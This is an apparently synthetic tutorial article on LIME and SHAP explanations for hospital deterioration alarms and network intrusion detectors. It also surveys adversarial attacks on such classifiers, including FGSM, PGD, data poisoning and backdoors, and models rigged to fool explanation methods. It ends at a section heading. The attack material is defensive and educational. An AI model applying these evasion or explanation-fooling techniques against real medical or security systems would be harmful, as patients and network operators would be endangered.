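# Local explanations (LIME and SHAP) for health-monitoring and network-security classifiers

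## Health and network classifiers and the ways they are attacked

A classifier is a program that takes a record, such as a patient's latest vital signs or a summary of a network connection, and returns a label or a score. A training algorithm derives its rules from past records whose outcomes are known. Hospitals use classifiers to warn staff that a patient is getting worse, and companies use them to pick out hostile connections from ordinary traffic. Many of these models combine their inputs in ways that nurses and security analysts cannot follow, so developers often add an explanation method. Two of the most widely used are LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides one prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Both assign a number to each input's contribution to a single output. Another proposed use of these numbers is to detect attacks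 on the model by looking for sudden changes in them. Evaluating this proposal requires some knowledge of what the models compute and what an attacker can change.

### A ward alarm and an intrusion detector

Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe a typical ward alarm. Their model turns 97 features (vital signs, laboratory values, nurses' notes, recent trends) into a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Their results supported the model's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Other systems need far fewer inputs. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* uses heart rate, blood pressure, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation, read once a second from 1,702 intensive-care patients. A cut-down record for such an alarm,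 with invented values, might be:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | 112 beats per minute |
| Oxygen saturation | 91% |
| Respiratory rate | 26 breaths per minute |
| Systolic blood pressure, now | 104 mmHg |
| Systolic blood pressure, lowest in past 24 hours | 98 mmHg |
| **Output** | **score 95: alarm** |

An intrusion detection system classifies network or host activity as benign or malicious. Many such systems never see the content of the traffic. They work on flows, each of which is a summary record of one connection. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, test models on several public datasets, one of which describes each flow by ten features. Here are those features with invented values for a remote login:

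| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| L4_SRC_PORT, L4_DST_PORT (ports at each end) | 51544, 22 |
| PROTOCOL | 6 (TCP) |
| L7_PROTO (application) | 92 (SSH, remote login) |
| IN_BYTES, OUT_BYTES | 3,164, 3,880 |
| IN_PKTS, OUT_PKTS (packets) | 23, 21 |
| TCP_FLAGS | 27 |
| FLOW_DURATION_MILLISECONDS | 2,310 |
| **Output** | **attack** |

### Why the models are hard to read

Health and network classifiers use the same few kinds of model. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions ("is the respiratory rate above 24?") that ends in an answer, and anyone can follow it. A random forest averages the answers of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Boosted trees are built one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is a popular program for building them, and eCARTv5 is a boosted-tree model. A neural network passes the inputs through layers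 of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions.

The model's owner can see all of this, but it is hard to follow because there is so much of it and the parts interact. One of Rajhans and Khawarev's forests has 200 trees, each up to 12 splits deep, so a single tree can have up to 4,096 end points. Even their small neural network, with layers of 64 and 32 units, has about five thousand weights. The effect of a high heart rate on the output depends on the other features, and no single part of the model records it. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* deals with this by converting its tree-based models into decision rules, which experts then refine. LIME and SHAP leave the model unchanged and explain its outputs one at a time.

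A local explanation describes why a model made one particular prediction. For the ward record above, it might list respiratory rate +0.20, oxygen saturation +0.15, heart rate +0.06 and current blood pressure −0.02. Each of these invented numbers is an attribution, the share of the output that the method assigns to that feature.

Churpek and colleagues rank eCARTv5's features globally, by how much the splits on each one improved the trees. The top four are the highest respiratory rate of the past day, the oxygen being delivered, the lowest systolic pressure of the past day and the heart rate. This ranking is the same for every patient, so a nurse cannot use it to find out why the alarm went off for a particular patient, whose breathing may be normal. Adding up the absolute values of local attributions over many records gives one kind of global ranking (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023, *Adversarial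 attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*), but the sum discards the direction of each effect and the differences between patients.

### Reading the performance figures

ROC-AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive record (a patient who deteriorates, a malicious flow) above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. eCARTv5 reached 0.834 on past admissions to 21 hospitals, compared with 0.766 for the National Early Warning Score, a points system that many hospitals use.

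An alarm also needs a threshold, and ROC-AUC does not measure performance at any particular threshold. The false positive rate is the share of negative records that trigger an alarm. *MultiCardioNet* cites a neural network on four vital signs that had a false positive rate of one third despite a respectable ROC-AUC of 0.814. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. At its lower threshold, eCARTv5 flags about half of the observations that precede a deterioration, with a precision of 9.0%, so roughly ten alarms in eleven are false. At the higher threshold, precision rises to 14.2% but the model detects fewer cases.

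Figures this low are normal where the event is rare. If 1,000 of a million flows are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1% raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so its precision is under 9%. The same detector's precision would be about 99% if it were tested on equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, as Rajhans and Khawarev do with two of their datasets. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) points out that if a test set has no benign traffic, precision is perfect by construction and false positives can't be measured. The same arithmetic applies to any detector that checks explanations for signs of attack.

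### Three places where an attacker can act

An attacker can alter a record at prediction time so that an unaltered model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this evasion. A network intruder controls one end of the connection and can pad or delay packets. The motive is less obvious in a hospital, but *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) gives fraud as one possibility. Some clinics already bill for unnecessary diagnoses, and insurers may come to ask for an algorithm's output as proof. Malware between the recorder and the classifier could alter an electrocardiogram (ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity) until the classifier returns the profitable diagnosis.

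An attacker who alters the training data or the parameters changes the model itself, so the damage remains after the attacker has left. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training records, most crudely by relabeling malicious flows as benign. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters directly, for instance as a supplier of the model or as a participant in federated learning, where several institutions train a model together by exchanging updates. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model misclassify any record containing a trigger pattern, so the attacker needs influence over both the training and the later input. Models that are retrained often are especially exposed. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can imitate corrupted sensors while an industrial plant's detector is retraining on live sensor data, so that the detector later misses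 the real attack.

The term "model compromise" applies only when an attacker has altered the model, through its training data or its parameters. It does not cover an adversarial input that fools an unaltered model, however bad the consequences. The operator can respond to an adversarial input by blocking the sender or repeating the measurement, and can keep the model. If the model has been compromised, the operator has to restore or retrain it and treat every prediction since the alteration as suspect.

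Some attacks target the explanation itself. The simplest in Baniecki and Biecek's survey changes the input so that the attributions change but the prediction stays the same. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) manipulated the model instead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, they built classifiers that discriminate by race or sex on real records but use an innocuous feature on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations look harmless.

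The adversary in that experiment is the model's own vendor, who wants to get a biased product past a regulator. An intruder who installed the same mechanism in someone else's model would both compromise the model and disguise its explanations. Baniecki and Biecek also list a backdoor of this sort, in which the trigger produces a wrong prediction but the explanation still resembles the original. Defenders who monitor explanations to find compromised models therefore have to account for attackers who know about the monitoring.

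### The standard test attacks

Researchers mostly generate adversarial inputs themselves, with a handful of algorithms that came out of image recognition. The oldest in regular use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

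Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model $f$ is about record $x$ with true label $y$. For each feature, the gradient gives the direction of change that increases the loss, and FGSM moves every feature by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. In a linear model with $n$ features whose weights have average magnitude $m$, these changes add up to shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

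Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step at a smaller size, each time pulling the record back inside a fixed bound around the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that PGD is about the strongest attack possible with gradients alone, but its strength depends on its settings. Rajhans and Khawarev at first found PGD weaker than FGSM when they used ten steps of 0.01, which cover at most 0.10, while the bound went up to 0.30. With steps of 0.05 or more, PGD overtook FGSM.

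DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), searches for a near-minimal change to a record that flips its predicted label. It approximates the model as linear around the current record, moves the record to where that approximation would change the label, and repeats until the model's actual prediction changes. The method does not guarantee the smallest possible change, but its changes were on average about a fifth the size of those FGSM needed.

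All three need gradients, and trees have no useful ones because a tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a split, then jumps. Query-based attacks instead submit records and observe the model's outputs. ZOO estimates a gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time, Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error, and HopSkipJump needs only the final label. The choice of attack can decide a study's conclusion. On a dataset of phishing web addresses, Rajhans and Khawarev averaged XGBoost's accuracy over attack sizes up to 0.3 standard deviations and got 0.98 under ZOO and 0.36 under Square Attack. The model only seemed robust under ZOO because ZOO's small changes mostly crossed no split and left the output unchanged.

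### Changes that describe no real flow or patient

These algorithms change numbers in a table, but those numbers stand for something. Mądry and colleagues chose their bound to capture how similar two images look. A picture of a dog still shows the same dog after every pixel shifts slightly. Slightly changing every number that describes a network flow is not guaranteed to preserve what the flow represents.

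An attack that can move each feature by 0.3 standard deviations, the largest change in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests, can make the login record above impossible. If packet counts in the training data have a standard deviation of 600, the attack can raise the incoming packets from 23 to 203 and leave the bytes at 3,164. That is fewer than 16 bytes per packet, but the headers of a TCP packet alone take 40. The attack can also change the protocol number from 6 to 7.5, which doesn't correspond to any protocol. The ward record can become impossible too. If both systolic pressure features have a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, the current pressure can fall to 98 while the lowest pressure of the past day rises to 104, but a patient's current reading can't be below the day's minimum.

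Researchers have two main remedies. The first is to constrain the attack. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) sorts flow features into those an attacker can modify, those that must be recalculated from the modified ones, and those that stay fixed. This removes the most obvious contradictions, though *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* acknowledges that its own constraints do not guarantee a flow anyone could send. The second, stricter remedy is to alter the real traffic and recompute the features from it. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) attributes the formal version to Pierazzi and colleagues, who require that a change be available to the attacker, preserve the malicious function, survive preprocessing and look plausible. Altering real traffic also shifts features the attacker did not intend to change. For these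 reasons, success rates measured on feature tables systematically overstate what an attacker can do.

They also make explanations harder to study. If attributions change sharply on a record with 16-byte packets, the cause may be the impossible combination of values, which a competent attacker would never send.

Attacks that respect real-world constraints can still succeed. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* reports that an attack by Tan and colleagues, which alters only outgoing packets as they are sent, evaded most of the classifiers it was tested against at least 64.2% of the time. In ECG research, Wiedeman and Wang recount that ordinary PGD leaves square-wave artifacts that no heart produces, but that Han and colleagues smoothed them away and the attack remained highly effective. Attackers outside the laboratory may not use gradients at all. Vassilev and colleagues report that, among 4,600 web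 pages a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, made by such means as cropping, masking or blurring images.

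## How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction

LIME and SHAP both run the classifier on altered copies of a record and use the outputs to estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Query-based attacks also submit altered records, but they use the outputs to find a change that flips the label. With either explanation method, the user chooses how to alter the records and what to compare the original with. These choices affect the attributions, which matters to anyone using changes in attributions to detect attacks.

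### LIME: a straight line around one record

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works the same way on a random forest as on a neural network. A classifier that is too complicated to summarize as a whole can still behave almost linearly among records close to the one being explained, and LIME fits a linear model to approximate it there.

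It first translates the record into on/off switches that a person can read. In a text, each switch stands for a word. In a table of vital signs, a switch can stand for "respiratory rate above 21". The procedure then has four steps:

1. LIME makes *N* copies of the record, each with a random set of switches turned off.
2. It turns each copy back into an ordinary record, submits it to the classifier and stores the output, such as the probability of deterioration.
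3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with the copy's distance from the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, using at most *K* switches. In the original version, Lasso (a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero) picks the *K* switches, and least squares then sets their coefficients.

The fitted model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as one minimization:

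$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the record, and $G$ is the set of linear models from which LIME chooses the surrogate $g$. Each altered copy has two forms, an ordinary record $z$ and a list of switches $z'$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the classifier and the surrogate. The kernel $\pi_x$, with distance $D$ and width $\sigma$, gives more weight to differences near $x$. The last term, $\Omega$, penalizes complexity. It is zero for a surrogate with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other.

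The time needed to explain a prediction depends on how long the classifier takes to run. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. They also name two limits. First, turning parts of the input on and off may not capture what the model responds to. For instance, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", switching patches of the image on and off will not reveal the rule. Second, if the model's output curves sharply even close to the record, no straight line fits it. With each explanation, the software returns an R² score, which is the share of the variation in the model's weighted outputs that the surrogate accounts for, so a user can at least notice a poor fit.

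### What LIME does with a table of numbers

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, mathematically analyzed how the public LIME software handles tables of numbers, such as vital signs and flow records. The software divides each feature into four ranges at the quartiles of the training data, so each range holds a quarter of the records. To make a copy, it picks one range at random for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the ends of that range. A feature's switch is on if the copy's value lies in the same range as the original's.

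The software draws each feature separately, even when two features rise and fall together in real data, so some copies describe patients or network flows that could not exist. The copies also depend only on the range each of the record's values falls in. If the top range for respiratory rate starts at 21, two otherwise identical patients breathing at 22 and 40 breaths per minute get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model gives them very different scores.

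With these defaults, the copies are not very local. A copy of the ten-feature login flow matches the original's range in 2.5 features on average, and the chance that it matches in all ten is about one in a million. The weights could correct for this, but the default weights hardly do. In Garreau and von Luxburg's notation, the weight of a copy that differs from the original in $m$ ranges is

$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

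where $\nu$ is the kernel width. The documentation of the LIME software gives the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. A copy that differs in every single feature then keeps 41% of the weight of a perfect match, however many features there are.

Garreau and von Luxburg also show that if the width is so large that all copies count equally, a feature's coefficient is the model's average output when the feature is in the patient's range, minus its average output when the feature is in one of the other three ranges. This difference is reasonable to measure, but it describes the model's behavior across the whole training data more than its behavior around one patient.

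For a linear model, LIME gives each feature a coefficient proportional to the model's own coefficient for that feature. A feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

### Kernel width, sample count and seed

The kernel width determines how much distant copies influence the surrogate. A narrow kernel makes LIME fit closely around the record but leaves few copies with much weight, so the result varies more from run to run. *OptiLIME* (2020) tested different widths on a small artificial dataset and found that wider kernels gave more stable coefficients but a worse fit.

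*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that unregularized LIME with a very small kernel width reduces to leave-one-out, which measures how far the model's output falls when each feature is removed in turn. Garreau and von Luxburg found that at certain intermediate widths, a feature's coefficient can cancel to zero even though the model uses that feature. According to *BayLIME* (2020), there is no effective way to find the best width. Many users will keep the default, which isn't tuned to their model or data.

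The sample count, $N$ in the steps above, controls random error and defaults to 5,000 in the software. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients settle around fixed values as $N$ grows, and they encourage users to make $N$ as large as possible. For kernel widths below 1 and more than about ten features, however, their proof requires too many copies to be practical.

The seed is the starting number for the random number generator. Two runs with the same seed, settings and software version use the same copies and produce the same attributions. Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible, but it does not bring the attributions closer to the values they would converge to with unlimited copies. A study that reports only one run does not show how much the attributions vary between seeds.

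The software also replaces the 2016 paper's final least-squares fit with ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients slightly toward zero, and uses its own rules to choose which features to show (at most ten by default). Garreau and von Luxburg found that the ridge penalty makes virtually no difference with 5,000 copies and ordinary kernel widths, but begins to matter when the kernel is narrow.

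### SHAP: dividing the output among the features

SHAP is based on the problem of dividing a company's profit fairly among its employees. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The problem is to decide how much of the total each employee deserves, given the profit for every possible group of employees. An employee may be valuable only when a certain colleague is also there, so comparing the profit with and without that employee is not enough.

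The Shapley value, from Lloyd Shapley's work on game theory in 1953, averages over all the groups an employee could join. For player $i$ among a set $F$ of players, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the profit when only the players in $S$ work, and the bracket is the profit that $i$ adds by joining them. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ arrive before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the profit that $i$ adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders.

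Shapley values divide a game's profit among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to classifiers under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), with features as the players and the model's output as the profit. Most classifiers can't accept a record with missing features, so someone has to define the output for a group of features when the others are absent.

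This is the purpose of background data, a set of reference records such as past patients or ordinary flows. To compute $v(S)$, SHAP keeps the features in $S$ at their values in the explained record, copies all other features from a background record, and submits the mixture to the model. It does this with every background record and averages the outputs:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\big(x_S,\,b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

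where $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(m)}$ are the background records and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. If $S$ contains only the respiratory rate, SHAP keeps the patient's 26 breaths per minute, fills in everything else from each of, say, 100 past patients in turn, and averages the 100 scores.

The attributions then add up:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i}\phi_i,\qquad \phi_0=v(\varnothing)$$

The baseline $\phi_0$ is the model's average output on the background data. Whatever order the features are added in, the successive changes in the output sum to the prediction minus $\phi_0$, so the averages of these changes over all orders have the same sum. LIME does not guarantee this property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and most later authors call additivity.

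Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy additivity, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. This is a strong argument for SHAP over other additive methods, but it applies only after someone has chosen $v$. Different definitions of an absent feature give different Shapley values, and each set is unique only for its own definition.

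"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also reports an experiment in which 30 participants divided a "sickness score" between fever and cough. The score was 5 if a patient had only one of the symptoms, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. Participants' answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the other methods tested. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives each symptom 1. The experiment supports the idea that SHAP divides credit in a way people find natural, but a reader who sees "fever +1, cough +1" would not guess that curing the cough raises the score from 2 to 5.

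### The choice of background data

For a linear model whose features vary independently, Lundberg and Lee give a formula that makes the role of the background plain:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,\big(x_i-\mathrm{E}[x_i]\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the model's weight for feature $i$ and $\mathrm{E}[x_i]$ the feature's average. Suppose a linear alarm adds 0.01 to its score for every extra heartbeat per minute. A heart rate of 112 gets an attribution of 0.32 against a background of ward patients who average 80, and 0.07 against intensive-care patients who average 105. Both are correct answers, to different questions. Similarly, an analyst who explains an intrusion alarm against benign flows learns how the flow differs from harmless traffic, and one who uses a mixture of benign and malicious flows learns something else.

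A single reference record is even more arbitrary. Chen and colleagues take a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and explain its prediction for a man against a record of all zeros. His gender gets an attribution of 0 if the developer coded male as 0 and −10 if the developer coded male as 1, even though the two models make identical predictions.

The formula for $v(S)$ above copies replacement values from background records without regard to the explained record, so they may not fit the features that stay. Chen and colleagues call this the marginal approach, and the SHAP software calls it "interventional". The conditional approach draws only values that plausibly go with the features in $S$. For a patient with low current blood pressure, it would also fill in a low value for the lowest pressure of the past day. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional approach in 2017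 but suggested the marginal approach as an approximation, because conditional values are hard to estimate.

The marginal approach may create impossible mixtures of feature values, while the conditional approach spreads credit among correlated features, including ones the model does not use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two generally agree only if the features are independent, which is untrue of the packet and byte counts in a flow. The marginal approach seems better for checking whether an attacker has altered a model, since credit for an unused feature would reflect the data rather than the model.

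### One patient, both methods

A small example shows how the methods relate. Suppose an alarm uses two signs, high heart rate and low oxygen, and gives these scores:

| High heart rate | Low oxygen | Alarm score | LIME surrogate, equal weights | LIME surrogate, distant points count less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| yes | no | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| no | yes | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
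| yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The patient has both signs and a score of 0.90. The high heart rate alone adds 0.10 to the score, and the low oxygen alone adds 0.30. Together they add 0.80, so half of the rise occurs only when both signs are present.

For SHAP, take a background in which neither sign is present, so the baseline is 0.10. There are two possible orders. If heart rate comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20; if it comes second, from 0.40 to 0.90. Its Shapley value is the average of the two rises:

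$$\phi_{\text{heart}}=\tfrac12\,(0.10+0.50)=0.30,\qquad \phi_{\text{oxygen}}=\tfrac12\,(0.30+0.70)=0.50$$

The two SHAP values add up to 0.80, the difference between the prediction and the baseline. SHAP splits the extra 0.40 from the combination equally between the signs.

If LIME uses each of the four rows once, with equal weights and no regularization, its best-fitting surrogate has slopes of 0.30 for heart rate and 0.50 for oxygen, the same as the Shapley values. But the surrogate's intercept is 0.00, so it predicts 0.80 for a patient whose actual score is 0.90. No linear model fits all four points exactly, and the equally weighted least-squares fit misses each by 0.10.

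Suppose each absent sign halves a point's weight. The patient's own row then has weight 1, the rows with one sign have weight ½, and the row with neither has weight ¼. The slopes become 0.37 and 0.57, and the surrogate predicts 0.86 for the patient. The surrogate is now more accurate for the patient, where LIME gives accuracy the most weight, but less accurate when neither sign is present, where it predicts an impossible score of −0.08. A kernel width of about 0.85 produces this halving. The default width for two features, 1.06, would instead multiply the weight by 0.64 for each absent sign and give slopes of 0.34 and 0.54. As the kernel narrows below 0.85, the slopes approach the leave-one-out values, 0.50 and 0.70. These add up to 1.20, more than the whole score, because leave-one-out counts the combined effect once for each sign.

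Other settings also change the explanation. If the user allows LIME only one feature, heart rate drops out. The software's default ridge penalty would halve both slopes in the equal-weight fit because that fit uses only four copies. With 5,000 copies, the penalty's effect is negligible.

SHAP's attributions also change if the background data changes, even when the model and the patient's record stay the same. Suppose half of the background patients have a high heart rate, as they might on a surgical ward, and none has low oxygen. The baseline rises to 0.15, the attribution for heart rate falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and the attribution for oxygen rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

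An attribution such as "heart rate +0.30" means little without the settings used to compute it. Sarpong and Commey argue that this is true of every method of this kind, and propose a ten-item checklist of the assumptions a study should report. The operator of a monitoring system also has to keep the background data, kernel and software fixed to tell whether a shift in attributions comes from the model or its input.

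### Four ways to compute SHAP values

The Shapley formula uses $v(S)$ for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature. The ECG classifier in *Explainable Federated Learning for Multi-Class Heart Disease Diagnosis via ECG Fiducial Features* (Sathi, Jany and colleagues, 2025) has nine features, which gives a manageable 512 subsets. The phishing dataset in Rajhans and Khawarev's experiments has 48 features, which gives about 281 trillion. The SHAP software therefore offers several shortcuts, and stating only "we used SHAP" doesn't identify which one.

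KernelSHAP works with any model and, like LIME, needs only its outputs. In fact it *is* a form of LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit to the values $v(S)$ gives exactly the Shapley values if it has no regularization and uses these weights:

$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the surrogate through both of those points and so guarantees additivity. In the two-sign example, this would make the surrogate pass through 0.10 and 0.90. LIME's kernel gives less weight to a copy the more it differs from the record, whereas the Shapley kernel gives high weight to subsets that are nearly full and also to those that are nearly empty. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features weighs 70 times as much as a subset of five.

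KernelSHAP is exact for the given background data if it covers all subsets of features. The R package *kernelshap* covers them all by default for up to eight features. With more features, implementations sample subsets, and the results vary with the seed. The "auto" setting in RAPIDS, a software library with its own version of KernelSHAP, is described as 2,048 subsets plus twice the number of features. Each subset requires a model output for every background record. Rajhans and Khawarev used 200 samples and 100 background records for their neural network. The automatic setting would have been 2,144 samples for the phishing data, so some of the variation in those attributions may be sampling noise.

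Even so, when Lundberg and Lee explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, KernelSHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer model evaluations than an older method that samples the orders in which features are added. LIME's values on the same trees could differ significantly from the SHAP values.

TreeSHAP works only for trees and tree ensembles, but it needs no sampling, so its results have no random variation. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explainable AI for Trees* how to compute the Shapley values from the splits and end points of each tree instead of submitting altered records to the model. According to *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, the running time grows with the number of trees, the number of end points per tree and the square of the depth, and no longer doubles with each feature. In one of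 Lundberg and colleagues' medical datasets, with 333 features and 10,745 visits, methods that query the model would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce low-variance estimates of the basic attributions alone.

TreeSHAP's values are exact for a chosen definition of an absent feature, and it supports two definitions. The interventional version uses background data in the way described above. The path-dependent version needs no background data. When a split depends on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training records that went down each. According to the documentation for SHAP's TreeExplainer, the current default is interventional if the user supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise. Two analysts can therefore run nearly the same code on the same model and get different exact values. The documentation recommends 100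 to 1,000 background records for the interventional version, and the running time grows in proportion to that number.

The remaining two variants are for neural networks and build on older methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, that also appear in security research. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradient along a straight line from a reference record to the explained record, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature between the two records. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity on the explained record with its activity on a reference record and passes the difference in output back through the layers to the input features.

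DeepExplainer extends DeepLIFT by averaging over many background records. It needs access to the network itself, not only its outputs. Its values are approximate because its rules for passing credit back through the network treat each layer as roughly linear. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of background records. According to SHAP's documentation, 100 records give a good estimate of the baseline and 1,000 give a very good one. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies DeepExplainer to an intrusion detection system, and so presents the sum of the baseline and attributions as an approximation of the prediction.

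GradientExplainer adapts Integrated Gradients by using many reference records instead of one. It draws them from the background data, picks random points between each of them and the explained record, and averages the gradients at those points. SHAP's documentation gives a default of 200 samples, and the user can set the seed. The method needs a model with usable gradients, so it can't explain a forest or XGBoost.

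| Variant | Access needed | Exactness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | Exact if it covers all subsets, otherwise a random estimate | Subsets times background records |
| TreeSHAP | The trees | Exact for the chosen treatment of absent features | Size of the trees; background records in the interventional version |
| DeepExplainer | The network's layers | Approximate | Background records |
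| GradientExplainer | The network's gradients | Approximate and random | Number of samples |

Access to the model also determines who can produce the explanations. A hospital that buys an alarm as a closed product can run LIME or KernelSHAP if the vendor lets it submit records freely, but it can't run the other three. LIME and KernelSHAP both send the model artificial records, and Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness with their rigged classifiers.

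### Log-odds and probabilities

Two sets of SHAP values can also differ because they are in different units. Many classifiers compute a log-odds score, then convert it into a probability $p$. The log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero for a probability of 0.5, about −2.2 for 0.1 and about +2.2 for 0.9. By default, SHAP's TreeExplainer explains an XGBoost classifier in log-odds and a scikit-learn random forest in probabilities. The attributions therefore add up to a change in log-odds for XGBoost and a change in probability for the random forest.

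In the two-sign example, the attributions of 0.30 and 0.50 are measured in probability. If SHAP explains the same alarm in log-odds, it gives 1.71 for heart rate and 2.69 for oxygen. The log-odds values are larger only because the same rise in probability, from 0.10 to 0.90, is 0.80 in probability and 4.39 in log-odds.

No fixed factor converts a change in log-odds into a change in probability. Adding 1.71 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.10 by 0.28, a probability of 0.50 by 0.35 and a probability of 0.95 by only 0.04. The choice of scale therefore affects any measurement of how much explanations have changed. If a detector's output for a flow goes from 0.99 to 0.999, the sum of the SHAP values rises by 2.31 in log-odds (more than half the distance from 0.10 to 0.90), but by less than 0.01 in probability. A monitor that works in log-odds could raise an alarm about a change that a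 monitor working in probabilities would not detect.

The order of the features can also depend on the units, so comparing ranks instead of sizes doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the background consists of two records. If we keep only the patient's heart rate and fill in the rest from each record, the model returns a probability of 0.70 both times. If we keep only the patient's oxygen, it returns 0.30 and 0.999. The average probabilities are 0.70 for heart rate and 0.65 for oxygen, so heart rate gets the larger attribution. In log-odds, the averages are 0.85 and 3.03, so oxygen gets the larger attribution.

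SHAP's documentation calls log-odds "more naturally additive", which is a reason to prefer them when a model adds up evidence internally, as boosted trees do. Nurses and analysts will probably find probabilities easier to read. TreeExplainer can explain XGBoost's predictions in probabilities, but only in its interventional version. LIME normally explains probabilities, so comparing LIME and SHAP on an XGBoost model with default settings mixes the two units. Rajhans and Khawarev warn that the raw attribution changes they measured for XGBoost and for their random forests are not directly comparable because the units differ. They divide each model's changes by that model's largest average change, which removes the units but also discards how large the changes were.

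## What explanations are used for in hospitals and security teams

Apart from the proposal to use them as attack detectors, LIME and SHAP have four main uses in hospitals and security teams: judging a single alarm, finding errors in a model, choosing its features and recording the reasons for a decision. Much of the published work is about single alarms, in the hope that doctors and analysts will make better decisions if they see the reasons. To test this, a study must compare the decisions people make without the model, with its prediction alone, and with the prediction and the explanation. If no group sees the prediction alone, any improvement may come entirely from the prediction.

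### Warnings during surgery

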